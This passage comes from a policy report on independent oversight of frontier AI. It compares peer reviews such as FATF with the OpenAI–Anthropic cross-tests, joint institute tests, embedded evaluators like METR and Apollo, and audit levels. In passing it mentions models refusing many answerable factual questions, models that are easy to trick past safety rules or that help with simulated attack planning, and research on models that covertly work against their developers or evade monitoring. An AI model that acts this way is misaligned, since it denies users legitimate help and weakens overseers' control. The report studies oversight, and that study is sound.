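8. The follow-up. The country gets three years to fix its main failings. Countries that do badly enough can end up on a public list.

The seventh step reverses the usual effect of consensus, which in many international bodies lets one friendly government block a criticism. At FATF, a criticism stands unless all the other members agree to remove it, so a country that wants a better grade needs more than one ally. But the same rule protects a grade that is too generous, which makes the choice of assessors important. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) drew up for its current round, assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own check the drafts but have no power to change a report.

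FATF reviewed its most powerful member, the United States, in 2026. Assessors visited in March, according to FATF (2026), and the plenary adopted their report in October. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the country scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and fully or largely met 30 of the 40 Recommendations. But Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) notes that it received the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. FATF put the country under enhanced follow-up, a stricter form of monitoring.

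Canada faced milder consequences after its own review, which FATF published in September 2026. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that Canada reached a substantial grade on only six outcomes, but it fell short on just four Recommendations and went into regular follow-up. FATF bases the type of follow-up on the grades, which leaves less room for favours to an important member.

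FATF had also given the United States its lowest grade for company ownership in 2016. In 2021, Congress responded with a law that made companies report their real owners. The Treasury then exempted companies formed in the United States, despite the blunt criticism from the American government's peers.

### What the public lists do

FATF keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious failings but have promised to fix them within agreed deadlines, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). For countries on the "blacklist", FATF asks its members to make banks carry out extra checks and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. At the end of October 2026, the blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

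National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks' legal duties come from American law, and that FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer with a link to a grey-listed country. Much of the pressure on listed countries comes instead from banks and investors who decide for themselves that those countries are risky.

The political scientist Julia Morse studied this pressure in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) by comparing how long listed and unlisted countries took to criminalize terrorist financing in the way FATF requires. She found that listed countries acted sooner. She attributes this largely to banks and investors, whose reaction matters most to countries that compete for foreign capital.

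In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. The true effect could be smaller, because FATF grey-lists countries with weak financial controls, and these countries may lose investors for other reasons.

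Lists with such effects attract lobbying. Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, reportedly told members of his party that Indian efforts had kept it there. Pakistan's government called this proof that India was using FATF against it, although Pakistan had admitted failings by agreeing to a plan to fix them.

Governments lobby both for and against other countries. Reuters reported that in October 2026 Japan pushed to have Myanmar removed from the FATF blacklist to make business with the country easier (*Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist*, 2026). FATF kept Myanmar on the list and said it would consider countermeasures if it saw no further progress by February 2027.

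Poor countries find it hardest to get good grades. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF's president as saying 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received low grades. Those grades may be accurate, but a poor country that loses foreign investment has less money to hire the investigators it needs. FATF (2022) has revised its listing process to focus on countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system.

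### Weaker and stronger reviews

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, relies on much gentler pressure. Each member writes a report on the safety of its nuclear power plants. The others read it, send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting about every three years. The Convention provides for no inspections, grades or penalties. Its drafters hoped that governments would improve their plants to avoid looking careless in front of each other.

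Japan had gone through several of these reviews before a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Article 8 of the Convention requires members to separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted it. In 2007 Japan invited a team of foreign experts through the IAEA. The team still judged the regulator to be effectively independent and suggested making this clearer in law.

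A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Japan's peers had relied heavily on what Japan told them about its own institutions. FATF grades outcomes separately from laws because it learned that a country can have good laws that do not work. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety have not gone nearly as far. In 2015 they could not agree on a Swiss proposal for binding rules on upgrading older plants, and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

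The OECD Working Group on Bribery has shown that peers can be tougher. It reviews whether its members punish companies that bribe foreign officials. Experts from two other members lead each review, and the country under review can't stop the group from adopting a critical report. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after warnings that the Saudis might stop cooperating against terrorism.

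The Working Group sent a team back to London and, in October 2008, criticized Britain's outdated bribery laws and warned that business partners might start making extra checks on British companies. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. British reformers had wanted a new law for years, so the Working Group does not deserve all the credit. Its members had a reason to be strict, since a British company that paid bribes could take contracts from their own companies.

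The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise aviation safety. Its audits are further from pure peer review because ICAO runs them and chooses the auditors, some of whom governments lend to it. ICAO publishes scores and can issue a public warning about an urgent danger. In 2015 its auditors found that Thailand had licensed airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered its own rating of Thailand's supervision. Thailand then reexamined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

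The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also uses its own staff and outside experts, often together with the World Bank, to assess countries' financial systems. Participation was voluntary when this programme began in 1999, and the United States did not complete an assessment until 2010, after its banks had helped cause a global crisis. Later that year the IMF made regular assessments compulsory for 25 countries with important financial systems. Outside assessors can still be wrong. In 2006 the IMF's assessors thought Ireland's banks were healthy, but two years later the Irish government had to guarantee their debts.

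The UN's Universal Periodic Review examines the human rights record of every UN member about once every five years. Any government may make recommendations during a three-and-a-half-hour session, and the government under review chooses which to accept. *More Honey Than Vinegar* (2016) defends this diplomatic approach as a middle way between universal standards and national sovereignty. But the approach works only if governments attend, and Lane (2026) argues that the review no longer covers every state because some have refused to cooperate or have withdrawn. Israel missed its review in January 2013, though it returned that October, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

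| Review | Who assesses? | Visit? | What is public? | Consequence of a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FATF | Mostly officials from other members | Yes | Report and grades | Closer monitoring, then a public list |
| Nuclear safety convention | Other members, from a national report | No | Most national reports; no grades | Questions at the next meeting |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | Experts from two members, then the whole group | Yes | Report | Repeat visits and public criticism |
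| ICAO | Auditors chosen by ICAO | Yes | Scores and urgent warnings | Other states may restrict flights |
| IMF | IMF staff and outside experts | Yes | Report, if the country agrees | No direct penalty |
| Universal Periodic Review | Any UN member | No | Recommendations and replies | Questions at the next review |

### Do governments judge each other fairly?

The Universal Periodic Review is a good place to look for favouritism because governments make their recommendations publicly and in their own names. Terman and Voeten (2018) found that governments are less likely to criticize their friends and allies. But governments accept a friend's recommendation more often than a nearly identical one from a government with weaker ties to them. So a biased reviewer may have more influence than a neutral one, at least over what governments promise, though they may not keep those promises.

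Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that the favouritism depends on the subject. Adversaries tend to criticize each other on sensitive issues that threaten a government's legitimacy, while friends keep to safer ones. For example, a government might press a rival about torture but encourage an ally to improve its services for disabled people. According to Terman, the more a subject could hurt the government under review, the more its relations with the reviewer matter.

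If states reviewing each other on AI behaved the same way, allies might ask each other for clearer paperwork and ask only their rivals about catastrophic risk. But this danger may be smaller than the human rights review suggests, because governments in that review can raise almost any human rights issue they like, while FATF's assessors have to cover every part of the standard and justify each grade against published criteria.

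Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen compared five peer reviews in *Fears of Peers?* (2019), using a survey and interviews with participants. Some reviews put much more pressure on governments than others. The difference depended more on how each review was designed and whether participants accepted pressure as a proper part of it. Neither the subject nor the organization in charge explained it. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a review of a new subject need not be weak, but the evidence is about what participants perceived, not what governments then did.

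Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, treats putting pressure on a government and accurately describing its performance as separate goals of a review. A review that embarrasses a government into passing a law may succeed even if its account of the problem was one-sided, but anyone deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release needs an accurate account first.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

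The frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic tried a small version of peer review in the summer of 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used its own tests, and each relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models in most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, apparently to avoid mistakes, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong. The Claude models were slightly better at keeping their operator's instructions secret but easier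 than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking safety rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published some results favorable to the other, which a company trying only to damage its rival would have left out. But each knew the other was testing its models at the same time, so a hostile report might have provoked one in return. Anthropic also acknowledged that it knew its own models better than OpenAI's, which made exact comparisons difficult.

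The exercise lacked most of what makes a FATF review demanding. The two companies did not agree on a common standard, grade each other or attach any consequences to the results. Neither examined whether the other had followed its own safety framework. The models were already on sale, so each company had judged its own models safe enough before its rival tested them.

A stricter version would have to cover models before release. A rival reviewing them could learn trade secrets and would profit from any delay it caused. Competition authorities might also object to two leading companies discussing when each should launch a product. These problems would be smaller if the rival supplied tests and someone else ran them.

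### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have also tested models together. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. That November nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members included the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

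The network had carried out three joint exercises by July 2025. In the first, a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1, the institutes learned that small differences in method could change a score. In the second, which Singapore led, they tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The institutes also used an AI model to grade the answers and found that people still had to check its grading.

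The third exercise dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. Much of the exercise was about how to test agents, since an agent's score can depend on settings such as how many attempts it gets. The institutes presented their findings as lessons about testing, not as a ranking of the models.

The institutes examine a model together, but this is not mutual evaluation of states, because no government answers to the others for how it supervises its companies. The exercises are useful preparation for peer review, which needs a standard that everyone measures in the same way. Assessors from Brazil and Sweden can check a country's banking laws against the same FATF text. But if two institutes get different results from the same AI model, the model's home government can choose the more convenient one.

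### Judges who will be judged next

Under peer review, no state or company judges itself, which meets the first of the three objections made under the rule. The second, that the judge has an interest, is harder to meet. A reviewer who will later be reviewed may be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment, and a reviewer with a grudge may be too harsh. In Vermeule's tennis example, fear of retaliation makes players more honest because false calls provoke their opponents. In peer review, accurate criticism can also provoke retaliation, so the same fear may keep reviewers quiet.

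This fear is stronger when there are fewer members. Suppose FATF drew each team of six at random from 39 other members. A country that had reviewed another harshly would have about a 15 per cent chance of being reviewed by someone from that country. If five AI states reviewed each other with teams of two, the chance would be 50 per cent. If only the United States and China took part, each would always be reviewed by the other.

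The leading AI states could reduce this problem by accepting assessors from countries with no frontier developers. These countries would have no developers for anyone to review in return, and their people would share in any harm. They have their own interests, so a mixed team would be safer than one drawn only from them. They may also have few experts, but FATF already trains assessors from countries outside its membership.

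The party under review should not choose its assessors. A company that invites a friendly competitor to test its model, and can invite a different one next time, is still close to assessing itself. So is a government that hosts a review on its own terms, as Japan did in 2007.

Published grades make favours easier to detect. If FATF's assessors gave a country a high grade for prosecuting money launderers but their report described hardly any convictions, anyone could notice the mismatch. For AI, the grades would need to cover whether a government's supervision works. Assessors could ask whether the regulator receives full test results, whether it can stop a release, and whether it has ever done so.

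A bad grade also has to have consequences. In FATF's case, these come mostly from banks and investors, and an AI review might have a similar effect if hospitals, insurers or foreign governments avoided models from badly supervised countries. But the more serious the consequences, the more governments will lobby, as they have over Pakistan and Myanmar. Consequences are also hard to impose on a country that others depend on. Few banks can do without the dollar, which may help to explain why the United States could narrow its company-ownership law despite FATF's low grade. Customers may find the leading AI models just as hard to give up.

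Peer review is also slow. FATF plans to assess its members once every six years, and at least 29 weeks normally pass between the visit and the plenary. That pace suits a review of how a government supervises its companies, but a developer could release a dozen models between two visits, and somebody else would have to judge each one.

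## Do evaluators placed inside AI companies satisfy the rule?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. Such an evaluator might keep up with a developer's new models better than a visiting peer reviewer could. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, after weeks of argument over what the evaluators could see and publish.

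### From pledge to contract

Developers used to bring in outside testers only shortly before a model went on sale. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that such testers can't catch bad behaviour during training, or in models that only the company's own staff use. Many researchers think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

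On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei suggested METR as one such team, and cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to the plan at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge the same day. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) reprints Amodei's passage on the plan and attacks it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

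Both companies also promised that evaluators could publish freely. Amodei wanted evaluators to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

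Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training.

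### The terms

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports further limits. The fullest accounts of Anthropic's terms are Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

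| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
| Who pays? | Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of it | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What is off limits? | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; some material OpenAI considers secret or risky | Anything OpenAI does not approve |
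| Access to staff | Employees may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI authorizes; Apollo may suggest names | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Who may redact? | Anthropic, in narrow categories defined in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information |
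| May the evaluator contest a redaction publicly? | Yes, without revealing what it hides | It may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It may say that restrictions affected its conclusions |
| How long? | "Ongoing", in Amodei's proposal | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Who can end it? | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | Any extension needs OpenAI's consent | Any extension needs OpenAI's consent; both intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

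Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives examples of what Anthropic means by independence, such as an evaluator not owning Anthropic shares or taking funding from the company. These conditions are stricter than the arrangement in the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR used free computing credit from OpenAI.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.

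Under an unusual rule, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also lets the company under assessment decide whether Apollo can publish some of the testimony.

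Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to that committee. It has promised to report which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused.

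METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Transluce does in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within the training run. But OpenAI selected the run and acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

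### The Forum's minimum conditions

The evaluators had already said what they wanted. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside assessments of AI, issued an open letter whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

1. A frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, give it other significant business, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
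2. Each company should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board directly. Redactions should be subject to a time limit and cover only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not be able to punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing it or by cutting off its funding.
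5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to meeting the fifth condition, although the Forum's exception does not cover model architecture. OpenAI does better on the second condition, since it has four assessors and Anthropic has only one with full access. Transluce's right to go to a board committee helps meet the third condition. But OpenAI's right to redact "other non-public information" is much broader than the Forum's list, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

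Some evaluators do badly on the first condition. Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Accenture partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Goodfire sells a platform for analysing models, and its investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

People with a stake in the Forum's conditions helped write them. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter in a personal capacity, and evaluators gain work and influence when companies have to admit them. Evaluators' interests mostly match the public's on wide access, but less so on how many evaluators a company needs or whether the money would be better spent on a government inspectorate. The letter does say that embedded evaluation should add to other kinds of oversight, not replace them.

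### Narrower than promised?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An outsider who can read those messages may learn about a problem that nobody thought to put in a formal record.

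If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This makes it hard for employees to report problems confidentially, and those OpenAI would be least likely to approve may have the most to report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine has its own interest in the matter, because its parent company has sued OpenAI.

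OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models most important for checking safety claims. Apollo called its pilot a first step, though it thinks truly independent evaluation needs the access an employee has. A short, narrow trial is a sensible way to begin, but it becomes a problem if OpenAI presents it as fulfilling Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that the company's announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord but did not mention the pledge.

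### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

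Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and repeated its commitment to embedded assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more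 specific about its reasons.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and employers seldom discuss such cases publicly. But OpenAI investigated the alleged breach itself, and one of the men it dismissed had helped outsiders write a report that embarrassed the company. Even if OpenAI's decision was fair, an employee choosing how much to tell Apollo or METR will remember it. The Forum's fourth condition would not have helped, because it protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them.

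### Social ties and revocable authority

A month before Anthropic signed its agreement with METR, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company because it was not independent enough, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could take back any authority it gave.

The first reason relies partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally count as conflicted, and that METR might have to withdraw under the same standard.

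This objection concerns apparent bias, so METR's conduct is relevant. In earlier reviews, METR criticized some of the reasoning in Anthropic's reports, and it disclosed the ties itself. A fair-minded observer might find that reassuring but would still want METR to keep anyone with a close friend or partner at Anthropic off the team. The field is small enough that an evaluator with no social ties to any developer may also have little experience with frontier models.

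The number of staff is a practical limit. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, another security specialist quoted there, calls the agreement the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both may be right, since six people can find serious faults without being able to rule out others.

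The October agreement partly weakened Gyges's criticism, because Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. The point about revocable authority still applies. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could protest, but it could not insist on staying. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator may therefore soften a criticism without being asked, and METR has acknowledged a similar pressure in its Hugging Face investigation.

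### The first reports

METR's first publication after the agreement still followed the old terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

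METR soon followed with a much larger report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had spent months on it, so the work began before the October agreement. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research.

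*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR learned by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

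Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was and how uncertain the company felt. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed. The omission matters because Anthropic's policy includes a doubling of the pace of progress in its threshold for automated AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold, though under the policy only Anthropic can decide whether it has.

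Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons. But readers have to take METR's word for part of the argument and can't judge whether METR overstates or understates the risk.

### The comparison with bank examiners

When Anthropic announced the agreement, it repeated Amodei's banking comparison and said that resident examiners find risks inside large banks before those risks reach the public. Like bank examiners, the evaluators work inside the company, but the comparison is misleading about their power.

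In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, stations examiners at the largest national banks. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them home when it dislikes their findings. Federal law lets examiners look into all of the bank's affairs, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. The examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, which they can't withhold to punish a critical examiner.

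METR reports to its own managers and the public. If it discovers that a safeguard doesn't work, it can tell Anthropic and publish a warning, but it can't order a repair or stop a release. A government could act on the warning if it had the legal power. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, but a lawsuit filed months after the event is a poor substitute for an official who can intervene while a model is still in training.

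Bank supervision also has weaknesses that embedded evaluation could avoid. Examiners' reports are normally secret, even from depositors, whereas METR and OpenAI's assessors are supposed to publish. Bank supervisors may also fail to use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

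### Which parts of the rule they meet

The evaluators do most to answer the objection that a company is a party to its own case, because someone outside the company now examines the evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic provides the most independence, since METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes. OpenAI's assessors have some of this independence, but only for questions, models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. Of the nine decisions in a release, outsiders now share in designing tests, running them and reporting the results. The companies still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards are adequate, whether to release it and whether to amend the policy.

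Placing evaluators inside AI companies only partly answers the objection about interest. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI do not depend on a fee from the company they assess, which removes the most obvious financial motive. But each company chose its evaluator, and the evaluator depends on the company for access. Nobody appoints an evaluator on behalf of the people a model might harm.

In judging apparent bias, Lord Hope's fair-minded observer would give the evaluators credit for disclosing their terms and ties, but would also notice that the company has the final say over disputed redactions and that an evaluator who complains publicly can't reveal the redacted words that would prove the complaint right. None of the evaluators can decide the matter afresh, as the court could in *Porter v Magill*. If METR concluded that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could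 release it anyway, and METR could publish its objections with some of the reasons redacted.

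## What separation of roles would satisfy the rule?

The rule would require someone other than the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Governments have separated roles this way in other industries, usually after a scandal or an accident, with mixed results.

### Three earlier splits

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and licensed reactors. At hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers expressed doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, and critics accused the commission of playing those doubts down. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

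The officials who licensed reactors no longer worked for an agency that also promoted nuclear power, but they were mostly the same people as before. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. Congress had also left the Department of Energy in charge of nuclear safety at its own weapons sites. An outside board has reviewed safety at those sites since the late 1980s, but it can only make recommendations.

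After Fukushima, Japan took nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 it gave the job to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners need parliament's consent to be appointed. The law bars the authority's staff, in principle, from moving back to jobs promoting nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time under the post-Fukushima rules to let a reactor restart, because the operator, at Tsuruga, could not rule out an active fault beneath it. But most of the authority's original staff came from the old regulator.

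The third case concerns auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. At the time, American accounting firms checked each other's work through peer review, and Deloitte's review of Andersen was favourable even though it came out a month after Enron went bankrupt. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. No more than two of the board's five members may be accountants, and it is funded by a compulsory fee, mostly on listed companies. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

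Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now do the hiring. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, though they deliberately pick many risky ones. Some of the board's own employees also had a conflict of interest. They had joined KPMG, one of the largest firms, or hoped to, and they helped it obtain secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

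### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues model their proposal for auditing frontier developers mainly on the PCAOB. The proposal starts with how much an auditor can see, and it defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some private documents | Anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
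| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; deeper access to several systems, staff interviews, past incidents | Problems in systems they did not sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; surprise inspections, checks on computer chips, several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

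A low-level audit can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks on a company's public chatbot and finds it well protected, while the company's engineers use a stronger model that has fewer safeguards and can change the company's own software. The finding is true of the chatbot but reveals little about the danger from the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by the end of that year, if investment began quickly. They designed AAL-4 for situations where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China, and call its findings "treaty-grade".

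The levels measure confidence in a finding, not how strict the standard is, so someone without a stake would still have to set the threshold.

### Who pays the auditor, and who watches it

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they examine and not to depend heavily on any one client. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay. They list several alternatives:

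- insurers
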